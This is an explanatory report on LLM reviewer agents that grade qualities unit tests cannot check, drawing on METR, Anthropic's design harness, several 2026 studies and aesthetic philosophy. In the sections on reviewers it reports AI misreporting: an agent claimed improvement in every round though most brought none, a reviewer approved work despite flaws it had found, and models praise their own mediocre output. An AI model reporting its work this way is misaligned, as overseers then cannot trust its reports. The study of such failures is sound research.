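# LLM reviewer agents and the grading of qualities that cannot be unit-tested

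## What a unit test can decide and what takes judgement

An LLM reviewer agent is a large language model (LLM) that inspects another AI agent's work, grades it against written criteria and returns a critique for the next attempt. Developers use one mostly to judge qualities that ordinary software tests cannot check. AI agents now build web pages, write stories and make small games, and a simple program can confirm that a game starts but cannot judge whether the game is fun.

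The usual way to check code is a unit test, a short program that runs one piece of code on a fixed input and compares the result with the answer the test's author expects. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, includes several in its 2025 study *Research Update*. One calls a text-slicing function on "hello" with the positions 0 and 3, and passes if the function returns "hel". Anyone who runs it gets the same pass or fail result, with almost no effort.

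Coding benchmarks do this at scale. In SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real issues from open-source projects, a model receives the codebase as it stood before the fix and a description of the problem, then writes a patch. According to Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, the benchmark applies the patch and runs the tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass.

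This report uses the following terms for grading work that such tests cannot settle. The generator is the agent that produces the work under review. An LLM judge is any language model that scores or compares outputs. A reviewer agent is an LLM judge that can also act, for instance by opening a page in a browser and clicking through it before grading. The rubric is the written standard, consisting of criteria, scales and weights. A check is a single yes-or-no criterion in a rubric.

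The use of LLMs as judges grew quickly in 2023. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4's choices between chatbot answers with people's choices and found over 80% agreement, about the rate at which people agreed with each other. The same year, according to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the G-Eval system had GPT-4 grade text against explicit criteria. The 80% figure comes from general chat and a judge model that newer ones have long since replaced, so it should not be assumed to hold for page design or fiction.

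### One web page, graded three ways

Suppose a generator has built a one-page bakery site with a photograph at the top, the opening hours and a button for ordering cakes.

In pointwise grading, the judge scores this page on its own, giving it, say, 7 out of 10 for visual design. In pairwise grading, the judge compares the page with another version and picks the better one. In yes-or-no grading, the judge checks whether the opening hours are visible without scrolling, whether the order button leads to a working form, and whether the photograph suits the business. An aggregation rule then combines the answers into one result. For example, the page might pass only if the form works and most of the other checks hold.

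Zheng and colleagues point out that the number of pairwise comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates, so ten versions of the bakery page make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. Single scores scale better, but they can miss small differences between two pages and are likely to shift more than pairwise choices when the judge model changes.

Yes-or-no checks are easier to audit than a score out of ten, but they can be just as subjective, as with "Is the page charming?" The check on the order form needs no judge, because a browser script can press the button and record what happens. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026) give a rule for building evaluations: use code for every check that has a ground truth, and keep a measure for the judge only if a rubric can define it.

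### Why a quality has no test

People say "you can't unit-test that" about at least three different situations, and the remedy depends on which one they are in.

Sometimes a test misses a quality because nobody has specified it. The bakery page has no phone number, which the owner would obviously have wanted, but no test catches the gap because the brief never mentioned it. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin, relies heavily on such unstated requirements. Examples include reusing existing abstractions and following a repository's conventions. One of its "thoroughness" criteria covers a prompt that names a bug in one part of the code when the same bug is also in a sibling part, and a good engineer would fix both. These requirements are not subjective, and an ordinary test can often check them once somebody writes them down.

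Other qualities are vague but have a measurable stand-in. A program can estimate legibility from the contrast ratio between the text colour and the background, and responsiveness from the loading time in seconds. Cognition quotes an extreme case from another benchmark, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in which the agent must write a faster version of part of a Python graph library. The hidden test times both versions on pairs of 300-node graphs and requires the new code to be at least 5,000 times faster.

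A check can pass when the quality it stands for is missing. Lime-green text on black, for example, passes any sensible contrast check but will still tire most readers. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) describes the general problem with a scheme from political science, in which an evaluator starts from a defined concept, chooses indicators for it, and obtains scores. The measurement is valid when people can meaningfully interpret the scores as statements about the concept. Under the paper's guidelines, evaluators therefore write down what their criteria miss. For a contrast check, that would include line length, typeface, and whether the text is worth reading.

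The remaining qualities, such as polish, humour and mood, exist only in somebody's judgement. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a harness that pairs a design generator with a separate reviewer, and writes that "whether a layout feels polished or generic is a judgment call." The harness's rubric covers both measurable and subjective qualities, with contrast ratios under craft and a distinct mood and identity under design quality. A script could measure the contrast, but the only facts about the mood are how people respond to the page, and people respond differently.

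A team that mistakes a missing requirement for a matter of taste will pay for a judge when adding one sentence to the brief would have been enough. If it mistakes a stand-in for the quality itself, it will get high-scoring pages that nobody likes.

### Code that passes its tests and still fails review

Open-source maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, reject a lot of code that passes its tests. This happens even though code should be the easy case, since tests were invented for it.

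In a 2025 study, METR gave 18 real issues from two open-source repositories to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's code passed the hidden human-written tests 38% of the time, plus or minus 19 points. METR's staff then read 15 of the resulting pull requests (proposed code changes) and judged that none could be accepted as it stood. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had documentation problems, three had formatting or typing problems, and one had a fault in its core function. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to repair a pull request that had passed, compared with an average of 1.3 hours for the original human work across the tasks.

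Four passing patches is a tiny sample, and the reviewers were METR's own staff. METR (2026) used a larger sample and outside reviewers. Four active maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for SWE-bench Verified issues and 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, without being told which were written by a model. The AI-written pull requests came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, from 3.5 Sonnet to Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written patches.

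That 68% means that a refusal partly reflects who is reviewing and when, so METR rescaled all its results to it, so that a model whose patches maintainers accept 34% of the time scores 50%. After the rescaling, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still about 24 percentage points below the test scores, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. METR also estimated the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, this was about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions.

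Only some of the refusals were a matter of taste. The maintainers recorded a main reason for each one. Some patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, which a more complete set of tests could have caught. Others were refused for code quality, which covered both verbose code and departures from the project's standards, and a formatting tool can often enforce such standards. The human patches show the subjective part best. Maintainers rated them on average about 90% of the way to being mergeable, but still refused almost a third. METR interprets this as a degree of subjectivity in the final step before merging, which seems right.

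The study does not show that agents cannot write mergeable code, because each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human contributors usually revise after review. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model in the sample dates from 2025.

Tests can also reject a valid patch over an implementation detail. OpenAI notes that tests taken from pull requests can be too strict, because they were written to validate one specific change, not to define what any correct solution must do. METR checked a small, non-random set of patches that had failed the automated grader, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. On SWE-bench Verified, at least, accepting bad patches appears to be a much larger problem than rejecting valid ones.

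Trying to write down a maintainer's judgement is a more direct way to find out how much of it cannot be reduced to rules. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for the first version of Cognition's benchmark, more than 20 maintainers spent over 40 hours per task turning their reasons for accepting or refusing a patch into explicit criteria. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the target as a patch good enough to merge, rather than one that merely passes tests.

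Conventional programs can do much of the grading. Injected tests check behaviour, and shell commands check building and formatting. The grader checks the agent's own tests by running them on the original broken code, where they must fail. Limits on files and changed lines catch patches that stray beyond the task. An LLM adapts tests to a solution's function names and sometimes checks where a change falls, but the criteria that depend on a model's judgement of the code are mainly those for quality, such as readability and idiom.

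One of the tasks helps show where the borders between these categories lie. The agent must create a C++ function, LOG_WARNING, and use it for every warning in a program. When a warning had several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent the first through LOG_WARNING and wrote the rest directly to standard error. LOG_WARNING also writes to standard error, so the output is the same as if every line had gone through it, and no test of the output can detect the difference. The maintainer's criteria still block the patch, because anyone who later changes where LOG_WARNING writes will separate the first line of these warnings from the rest. Although this resembles a style preference, it belongs with the unspecified requirements. The task left out a requirement about how the program should behave after later changes, the reason for that requirement can be stated clearly, and a script that searched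 the source for the pattern could probably find violations.

Writing down the criteria still requires some judgement. Lu and colleagues call rubric design inherently subjective, since the maintainer has to choose which criteria block a merge and how much weight to give the others. Because these choices are written in the rubric rather than made in each verdict, other people can read and dispute them.

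Newer models have not closed the gap. Version 2.0, from October 2026, has 43% more blocking criteria and larger tasks. The best model Cognition reported at its launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%, against 54.6% on version 1.1. (These are weighted totals over the criteria, with zero for any solution that fails a blocking one, so they are not pass rates.)

### Measuring agreement

When a quality exists only in people's judgement, the way to test an LLM judge is to compare its grades with people's grades. A few statistics measure this agreement, and they can give very different impressions of the same judge.

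The simplest measure of a judge is accuracy, the share of cases in which it matches the human answer. Accuracy means little without the rate that guessing would achieve. In the 2023 chat study by Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 matched human choices 85% of the time excluding ties and 66% including them. Adding "tie" as a third option also lowered the guessing rate from 50% to 33%, so the drop does not mean the judge got worse. Interpreting a judge's accuracy also requires the human ceiling, the rate at which people agree with each other, which here was 81% without ties and 63% with them.

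Cohen's kappa builds the correction for chance into the figure:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the agreement observed and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Suppose two raters each choose the better page in 100 pairs and agree on 62 of them, where chance alone would produce 50 agreements. Kappa is (0.62 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.24, so their agreement is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance.

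Expected agreement depends on how often each rater gives each answer, so raw agreement can mislead when reviewers are lenient. Suppose a judge and a human each approve 90 pages out of 100. If they chose those pages at random, they would still be expected to agree on 82: 81 that both approve and one that both refuse. If they actually agree on 86, kappa is 0.04 / 0.18, or about 0.22, slightly lower than for the pair who agreed on only 62. A judge can therefore agree with a human on 86% of pages and still be poor at spotting the bad ones.

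Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, so its scale is much the same as kappa's. For the pair who agreed on 62 choices, alpha is also about 0.24 if the two options were equally popular overall. Researchers use alpha when they have more than two raters or when some grades are missing. It can also treat a 6 against a 7 as a smaller disagreement than a 2 against a 9, which the basic form of kappa cannot do.

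Rank correlation ignores the scores and compares the order. Spearman's version, when there are no ties, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between an item's two ranks and $n$ the number of items. If a human ranks five pages 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and the judge ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and the correlation is 0.8. This suits a judge whose job is to pick the best of several drafts. It is the wrong statistic for a judge that decides whether a draft passes. A judge that gives every page exactly two points more than the human does has a perfect rank correlation of 1 and never once agrees on the score, and with a pass mark of 7 it will approve pages the human graded 5. DeShong and colleagues report exact and within-one-level agreement alongside Spearman's correlation.

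LLM judges may agree because they make the same mistake, so their agreement can't establish that their scores are correct. DeShong and colleagues had five LLM judges score an AI coach for dental hygiene students. On six of seven measures, the rank correlations between the two judges running on local hardware and the commercial judges were about as high as those among the commercial judges. No dental hygiene expert has graded the same answers, so we don't know whether any of the five judges scored them correctly.

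## How a reviewer agent grades work and sends it back

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, starts its sessions and passes its output along. Anthropic's design harness runs a generator and a reviewer agent in a loop. In March 2026, the company published a detailed account of it by Prithvi Rajasekaran, an engineering lead at Anthropic Labs according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development*.

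Rajasekaran took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. Two other Anthropic employees, Prabaker and Wilson (2026), point out in a talk about the same work, *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*, that the harness copies only this division of roles. It does not train either model.

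Two agents are used because a model asked to grade its own work tends to praise it, even when a person can see that it is mediocre. A separate reviewer doesn't fix this by itself, because it is also a language model and also tends to be generous to machine-made work. But Rajasekaran claims that it is much easier to make a separate reviewer sceptical through its instructions than to make a generator critical of its own work.

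### From the rubric to the next draft

Rajasekaran first wrote a rubric with four criteria and put it in both agents' prompts, so the generator had the grading criteria from the start. Design quality covers whether the colours, type, layout and images form a coherent whole. Originality covers whether the page shows signs of deliberate choices. A page fails this criterion if it uses unmodified stock components, or the purple gradients over white cards typical of AI-made sites. Craft covers technical execution, such as spacing and heading hierarchy. Functionality covers whether visitors can find the main actions and complete a task without guessing.

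Design quality and originality carried more weight than craft and functionality because Claude's pages were usually competent and usable already, but bland. The weights correct for one model's weaknesses and don't imply that a striking page matters more than a usable one. A team whose generator makes attractive pages with broken forms would probably want to reverse the weights.

Rajasekaran then calibrated the reviewer with a few example designs and detailed breakdowns of their scores, to bring its grades closer to Rajasekaran's own preferences and stop them drifting from round to round. Prabaker and Wilson say the team also used reference websites. A fixed set of human-graded examples, like these designs, is called an anchor set, and a team can reuse it later to check whether the reviewer still grades the same way.

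The generator then builds a page in HTML, CSS and JavaScript. The reviewer opens it through Playwright, a tool that lets a program control a web browser. It navigates the live page and takes screenshots, then scores each criterion and writes a critique. After each critique, the generator must either refine the current design, if the scores are improving, or abandon it for a completely different look. In later experiments, according to Prabaker and Wilson, the reviewer could also ask for a fresh start. This option matters because an agent that only revises its first draft never tries a different idea.

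Each run had 5 to 15 rounds and could last up to four hours, partly because using a live page takes longer than looking at a screenshot.

### A weighted score, with invented numbers

Anthropic's account gives no figures for the weights, so the weights and scores in this example are invented. Suppose the generator made two drafts of the bakery page. One is a tidy template, and the other is bolder but harder to use.

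| Criterion | Weight | Tidy template | Bold draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design quality | 0.35 | 5 | 7 |
| Originality | 0.35 | 3 | 7 |
| Craft | 0.15 | 9 | 6 |
| Functionality | 0.15 | 9 | 5 |
| **Weighted score** | | **5.50** | **6.55** |
| **Plain average** | | **6.50** | **6.25** |

The weighted score is the sum of each score times its weight. The template gets 0.35 × 5 + 0.35 × 3 + 0.15 × 9 + 0.15 × 9 = 5.50. The template would win narrowly if all the weights were equal, but the bold draft wins by more than a point with the heavier weights on design quality and originality.

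The weights also affect what the generator does next. One more point for originality adds 0.35 to the total, while one more point for functionality adds only 0.15, so a generator trying to raise its score gains little by fixing the bold draft's weakest feature. If that 5 for functionality means that customers can't find the order button, high scores for the page's appearance keep the average up despite a serious problem.

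### What happened over the rounds

In Rajasekaran's runs, the reviewer's scores generally rose and then levelled off below the maximum. The designs also became more complicated as the generator responded to critiques with more ambitious solutions. Later versions tended to be better as a whole, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a middle version to the last one. A team using such a loop should therefore keep every version rather than automatically ship the final one.

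The rubric influenced the designs in ways its author had not intended. Its phrase "the best designs are museum quality" pushed the pages towards one particular look. Even the first drafts, made before the reviewer had given any feedback, were noticeably better than pages made without the rubric. Some of the improvement therefore came from telling the generator what good design means, which takes almost no effort, rather than from the review loop.

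One request was for a website for a Dutch art museum. By the ninth round, the generator had produced a polished dark landing page, much as Rajasekaran expected. In the tenth, it discarded that design and built a three-dimensional room with a checkered floor and paintings on the walls, where visitors moved between galleries through doorways.

It is hard to know how much to make of this, because Rajasekaran chose it as a notable example and does not report how often such leaps occurred. The generator also had standing instructions to change direction when a design wasn't working, so the leap might have come more from those instructions than from anything specific in the ninth critique. The example still complicates the decision about when to stop. Stopping when the scores level off saves money, but a team that had stopped this run after nine rounds would have had a good, ordinary page.

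### Contracts and minimum scores for whole applications

Rajasekaran then adapted the loop to build complete applications by adding a third agent, a planner, which expands a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. Rajasekaran instructed it to be ambitious about features but to leave out technical detail, because a technical mistake at this stage would spread through everything built afterwards. The generator then works in sprints, one feature at a time.

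Before each sprint, the generator proposes a contract that states what it will build and how to verify that it works. The reviewer checks the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree. The generator writes code only after that. Prabaker and Wilson describe the reviewer's job at this point as challenging excessive scope, weak tests and missing edge cases.

When the sprint is finished, the reviewer clicks through the running application as a user would and also tests the server and the database. It grades four criteria adapted from the design rubric: product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each has a minimum score, and the sprint fails if any score falls below its minimum, so a high score on one criterion cannot make up for a failing score on another. If the invented bakery example required at least 6 on every criterion, both drafts would fail, the bold one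 on functionality and the template on design quality and originality.

The planner turned a one-sentence request for a program for making retro video games into 16 features spread over ten sprints. The contract for the third sprint contained 27 criteria for the level editor. Anthropic's *Harness design for long-running application development* lists some of the failures the reviewer found. A tool meant to fill a rectangle with tiles placed them only where the user started and stopped dragging. The delete key did not remove a selected object, because the code required two conditions and clicking the object met only one. A request to reorder animation frames failed because the server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number.

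These are all requirements, not matters of taste. A one-sentence request leaves them unstated, and the two agents write them down in the contract. Much of the reviewer's value in this version seems to come from specifying behaviour in detail and then trying it.

In early runs, the reviewer graded poorly. It found real problems, then decided they were not serious and approved the work anyway. It also tested superficially and missed less obvious bugs. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for judgements that differed from Rajasekaran's own, and rewrote its prompt to correct them. The reviewer then graded reasonably, in Rajasekaran's view, but it still missed small layout problems, awkward interactions and bugs in deeply nested features.

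### What the reviewer costs

Rajasekaran also gave the game maker's one-sentence prompt to a single agent running Claude Opus 4.5, the model used throughout the harness. The single agent took 20 minutes and cost $9, while the harness took six hours and cost $200. The single agent's program looked plausible, but its games did not work because the characters on screen did not respond to the controls. In the harness's version, Rajasekaran could move a character and play, although the character overlapped with a platform after jumping and then got stuck behind a wall too high to jump.

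The extra $191 paid for more than a reviewer. The harness also had a planner, contracts and a much longer list of features, and there was only one run of each kind, so the comparison can't show which of these differences made the game playable.

A later run gives a better idea of the reviewer's share of the cost. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, which could work coherently on a large build for more than two hours. Rajasekaran dropped the sprints and had the reviewer inspect the whole application after each long build. The request was for a music production program that runs in a browser, and the run took 3 hours and 50 minutes and cost $124.70. The reviewer's three inspections cost $10.39, about 8% of the total. The two rounds of rebuilding that followed its critiques cost $42.77, about four times as much as the inspections, which brought reviewing and revising to about 43%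 of the total.

The reviewer found that several central features appeared in the interface but did not work. Users could not drag clips along the timeline, and the record button switched on and off without capturing anything from the microphone. The reviewer could not hear the music, so it was less useful for judging the songs.

Rajasekaran also found that the reviewer was less useful with the newer model. With Opus 4.5, the applications were at the limit of what the generator could do alone, and the reviewer caught significant problems throughout. Opus 4.6 could handle many of the same tasks reliably by itself, so the reviewer was unnecessary overhead for those, but it still helped with the parts that were difficult for the new model. A team should therefore repeat the comparison with and without a reviewer whenever it changes the generator, because the new generator's work may nearly always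 be right without review.

### One engineer's judgement

All of this evidence depends heavily on one person, Rajasekaran, who wrote the rubric, provided the graded examples, changed the reviewer's instructions when the two disagreed, and then assessed the results. The tuning was meant to make the reviewer agree with Rajasekaran, so their eventual agreement is little evidence that professional designers or ordinary users would agree too.

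Anthropic reports no blind comparison, in which people would rate the pages without knowing which process or round had produced them. This matters most for the claims about design, because someone who has watched a page develop for four hours knows which version is supposed to be better. The claims about function are stronger because anyone can check whether a key moves a character, but they come from a handful of examples. InfoQ's summary that human oversight "remains important for initial calibration" if anything understates its role, since Rajasekaran's judgement shaped the reviewer at every stage.

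### Writing agents that review each other

Anthropic's design loop has one reviewer applying one person's taste, and the "museum quality" episode shows how easily that can make the results look alike. In *LLM Review*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in fiction by having several writing agents review each other.

Their system runs three copies of the same model with different personas, such as a humanistic writer and an ecological writer. Each copy writes a science fiction story of about 300 words from the same prompt, then comments on the other two drafts but cannot reject them. Each copy then revises its own story using the comments it received, without seeing the others' revisions. The researchers call this blind peer review, although the system hides the revisions rather than the reviewers' identities.

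The researchers compared blind peer review with four other arrangements on 100 prompts, using GPT-4o to score the stories from 0 to 5 on five qualities, including character depth and world-building. With Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, as the writer, blind peer review averaged 4.00 across the five qualities, while a single agent writing one draft averaged 3.54. One teacher commenting on several students' stories, the arrangement closest to Anthropic's, averaged 3.64. A group discussion in which the agents kept reading each other's new drafts averaged 3.84. Three rounds and three agents gave the best results overall, and adding more agents lowered every score.

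Blind peer review beats the discussion by only 0.16 points, and this is the fairest comparison because both methods use three agents and three rounds. Blind peer review uses about nine times as much computing as a single draft, and the study did not test what a single agent could do with the same amount, for instance by writing nine stories and submitting the best.

Nine students also scored stories, but only those from blind peer review, so no person compared the methods. The study's automatic measures of novelty favour blind peer review too, but they mostly measure how far a story departs from about 1,000 older science fiction novels. They do not measure how much the three agents' stories differ from one another, and the researchers' argument about convergence depends on that difference. Hiding revisions is sensible and easy to try, but the evidence that it keeps stories distinct is indirect.

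### Separating the critique from the extra attempts

A generator might improve its work over several attempts even without a reviewer. Sansford, Law and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Vision-Guided Iterative Refinement for Frontend Code Generation*, using 600 real requests for web pages. Claude Sonnet 4.5 looks at a screenshot of the page and criticises its appearance. A second critic turns these comments into suggestions about the code, and the generator revises the page, up to three times. A judge model scores every version from 1 to 10 on four criteria, and the overall score is the average of the four.

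| Generator | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Best version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distill-Qwen-14B | 5.24 | 5.56 | 5.64 | 5.69 | 6.17 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.44 | 7.71 | 7.82 | 7.86 | 8.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.58 | 7.96 | 8.02 | 8.05 | 8.40 |

When the researchers asked the smallest model, Distill-Qwen-14B, to improve its page without any critique, its score rose by 1.5%, compared with 6.2% after one round with the critics. For that model at least, most of the improvement came from the critique, although the round with critics also used about twice as many tokens (the units of text by which providers charge).

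The results match Rajasekaran's impressions quite well. Most of the gain over three rounds came in the first, and the best version often was not the last. For Sonnet 4.5, three rounds used about 20 times as many tokens as the first draft alone, and the second and third rounds together added less than 0.1 points. Part of the apparent gain in the "best version" column may come from the judge's errors, because the same judge chose the best version and supplied its score, so it could have picked a version it happened to overrate.

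Sansford and colleagues checked the judge on 200 pairs of pages for which people had a clear preference. It agreed with them on 69.5%, disagreed on 22% and gave equal scores to the rest. The researchers did not ask people to compare the pages before and after revision, so the study shows only that critiques from one model raise the scores given by a judge model that agrees with people moderately often.

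A test on games more closely resembles Anthropic's harness for whole applications. In *Harness-of-Harness*, Yan, Su and colleagues (2026) built a loop with a planner, a developer and a tester, all running GPT-5.5. The tester plays and inspects a read-only snapshot of the game, then reports to the planner, which decides what to do next. On 45 game-building tasks, three rounds of this loop scored 71.52 out of 100 on the benchmark's own scale, while the same model scored 58.24 after three passes without the planner and tester.

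Two rounds of the loop scored 64.84 with fewer tokens than the three plain passes used, so extra computing does not explain the difference. When Yan and colleagues withheld the tester's evidence from the planner, the score after three rounds fell to 65.23, still about 7 points above plain repetition. So roughly half of the loop's advantage depended on the tester's findings, and the rest presumably came from planning and the division of work. Anthropic's comparison of a single agent with a full harness could not separate these effects.

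The benefit also depends on how good the generator is, as Rajasekaran noticed. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a base model and a version trained to build better interactive pages. A reviewer played their mini-games and sent back criticism. The base model's score peaked at 75.2 after two rounds of revision. The trained model scored 75.3 on its first attempt and reached 76.9 after three rounds, so training had replaced most of the reviewer's contribution.

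### Choosing a reviewer and what it can see

There is less evidence than one might expect for giving the reviewer a fresh session, with no memory of how the work was made. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and measured reviewers by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. A fresh session scored 28.6%, clearly better than the 21.7% for reviewing the work twice in the original session. But a single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and its difference from the fresh session was not statistically significant. All of these scores are low, which fits Rajasekaran's experience that a separate reviewer achieves little until someone tunes it.

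Using a different model as the reviewer may help more. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tested this on 100 olympiad mathematics problems whose answers a program can check exactly. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved 52 of them alone. After one round of review and revision, it solved 64 with gpt-oss-20b, a model from a different family, as the reviewer, and 58 when it reviewed its own answers, which was not a significant gain. A much weaker reviewer, Llama 3.1 8B, changed none of the final answers and doubled the tokens used.

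As a reviewer, Gemini rejected 35% of its own correct answers, while gpt-oss-20b rejected only 2% of them. Most of Gemini's mistaken rejections did no damage because Gemini, as the generator, gave the same answer again. In the three cases where it changed a correct answer, the new one was wrong. A reviewer that wrongly rejects answers can therefore seem safe just because the generator doesn't change them.

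Even good criticism may not lead to a good revision. In 12 of the 28 cases where gpt-oss-20b sent an answer back, Gemini replaced one wrong answer with another. *AUV-Bench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models that correctly diagnosed visual flaws in interfaces did not consistently repair them. Tanveer's result comes from one generator and one subject with exact answers, so we should not expect the same 12-point gain for stories or web pages.

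Access to the right evidence can matter more than the choice of model. Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, had an agent repeatedly edit a sign-up page to attract more sign-ups from simulated visitors. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of the rounds brought no improvement. A separate, stronger model then served as a deliberately sceptical judge. It read the files and every change but could not see the number of sign-ups. Of the changes it accepted, 44% had made the page perform worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements.

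The simulated visitors followed an invented formula based on features such as page size and the number of steps. The judge failed partly because it couldn't guess that formula, and real visitors might behave differently. In the experiment's second task, where the files contained everything needed to verify success, the same judge stopped accepting changes that brought no improvement.

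## Whether taste can be written down as a rubric

One engineer wrote the rubric in Anthropic's design harness, and two of its four criteria, design quality and originality, are largely matters of taste. Philosophers and education researchers have argued that no list of criteria can settle such matters. If they are right, another team could not reproduce the engineer's taste just by copying the rubric.

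### The argument from aesthetic terms

In *Aesthetic Concepts* (1959), the philosopher Frank Sibley divides remarks about art into two groups. Anyone with normal eyesight and intelligence can confirm that a painting uses pale blues or has kneeling figures in the foreground. Seeing that the painting is balanced, serene or lifeless takes taste, by which Sibley means an ability to notice things, not personal liking. He calls words that require taste to apply "aesthetic terms".

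Applied to rubrics, the argument runs as follows:

1. No list of non-aesthetic features guarantees that an aesthetic term applies.
2. A rubric is such a list, with a rule for combining the items.
3. So a rubric cannot settle whether a page is elegant, lively or dull.

Sibley defends the first premise by comparing aesthetic terms with other words. "Square" has exact conditions: four equal sides and four right angles. "Intelligent" is looser, because no single ability is essential. But skill at chess never counts against intelligence, only towards it, and a person with enough such abilities is undeniably intelligent. A contract exists if there is an offer and an acceptance, unless something like fraud cancels it.

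"Delicate" doesn't work in any of these ways. A vase can be pale pink, slightly curved and lightly mottled without being delicate. Pale colour and slimness are typical of delicate things, but equally typical of insipid ones. The same feature can even have opposite effects, as when a regular metre makes one poem powerful and another monotonous. Sibley accepts that a vase's grace depends on its visible features, perhaps on one particular curve. But the curve makes the vase graceful only in combination with all its other features, so a longer list or a more precise vocabulary would not produce a rule.

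Taste can sometimes be partly written down as rules. A rule can exclude a description, since a painting made up entirely of pale pastels cannot be garish. A rule for when a description applies sometimes nearly works too. For example, thinner glassware is usually more delicate.

The second premise is easier to dispute. Sibley's claim is about non-aesthetic features, and many rubrics also include aesthetic ones. Anthropic's rubric, for example, includes a distinct mood and identity, which takes taste to recognise. *Aesthetic Appraisal*, a later paper responding to Sibley, points out that people can often define aesthetic concepts through other aesthetic concepts, although no descriptive property is sufficient for them. A rubric's writer can therefore avoid the argument by using aesthetic words, but this splits one question of taste into several smaller ones, which the judge still needs taste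 to answer.

Sibley's conclusion also leaves room for rules that often give the right answer. He imagines a person without taste who works out some rules by shrewd observation and "might frequently say the right things". Sibley objects that this person is only guessing, but a team with a reviewer agent may not mind if the guesses match people's judgements often enough. The team should worry more about his warning that a slight change in the object could ruin the calculation at any time. A generator makes many slight changes as it revises a page to satisfy a rubric, so a judge whose grades match people's on first drafts may not match them on later ones.

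*Why Aesthetic Value Judgements Cannot Be Justified* starts from Sibley's thesis and reaches the more sceptical conclusion that aesthetic qualities are incommensurable even between very similar works, so people have no rational basis for comparing them. This would undermine pairwise grading as well as scores. But a bakery choosing between two pages mainly needs to know which one its customers prefer, and it can find that out even if no one can justify the preference.

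### Grading students by preset criteria

Universities face the same problem in practice when they grade essays, designs, performances and other student work with no single right answer. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, compares two ways of grading such work. In analytic grading, the marker scores each preset criterion and combines the scores by a rule. In holistic grading, the marker judges the whole work first and then explains the judgement. Sadler argues that the two methods would give many works different grades even if the markers made no mistakes.

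Any rubric includes only a small share of the possible criteria. Public rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12, while one collection drawn from published lists had more than 50 and was still incomplete. Some works are outstanding for reasons the rubric doesn't list, and a marker who applies it strictly has to ignore those reasons because the teacher has told students that only the listed criteria count.

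Adding up separate scores also cannot represent how criteria interact. Six criteria form 15 pairs and more than 40 larger combinations, any of which might matter. On the bakery page, a very plain layout and a very odd typeface might each be a weakness but be charming together.

Sadler proposes a demanding test for a set of criteria. Every outstanding work, existing or possible, should excel on all of them, and every work that is strong on all of them should be of high quality. According to Sadler, experienced markers encounter exceptions to both rules. Markers often respond by adjusting the scores on the criteria until the total matches the grade they already believe is right.

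Sadler bases these observations on conversations with academics and doesn't estimate how often the problems occur. A small study supports Sadler's description of how markers work. In *Mark my words*, Bloxham, Boyd and Orr (2011) asked 12 lecturers from two universities to think aloud while grading two assignments. The lecturers judged the work as a whole. Many did not use the written criteria, and those who did mostly used them afterwards, to refine, check or justify a grade.

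This doesn't show that holistic grades are more accurate. Sadler acknowledges that the previous piece or knowledge of the student can sway holistic markers, and that markers can gradually become more lenient or severe. In some fields, simple formulas have matched or beaten expert judges, and formulas with random weights have sometimes worked almost as well as those with carefully fitted weights. Sadler doubts that these results carry over to student work, because no later event reveals what grade an essay deserved. Web pages are a partial exception, since a team can count orders or ask visitors what they think.

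One of the objections is also weaker for AI agents. A team does not have to tell a generator the grading rules in advance, so a reviewer agent can report a strength or fault that its rubric leaves out. The team can then decide whether to add a criterion, although it would have to regrade earlier versions to keep the scores comparable.

### A page that meets every criterion and is still dull

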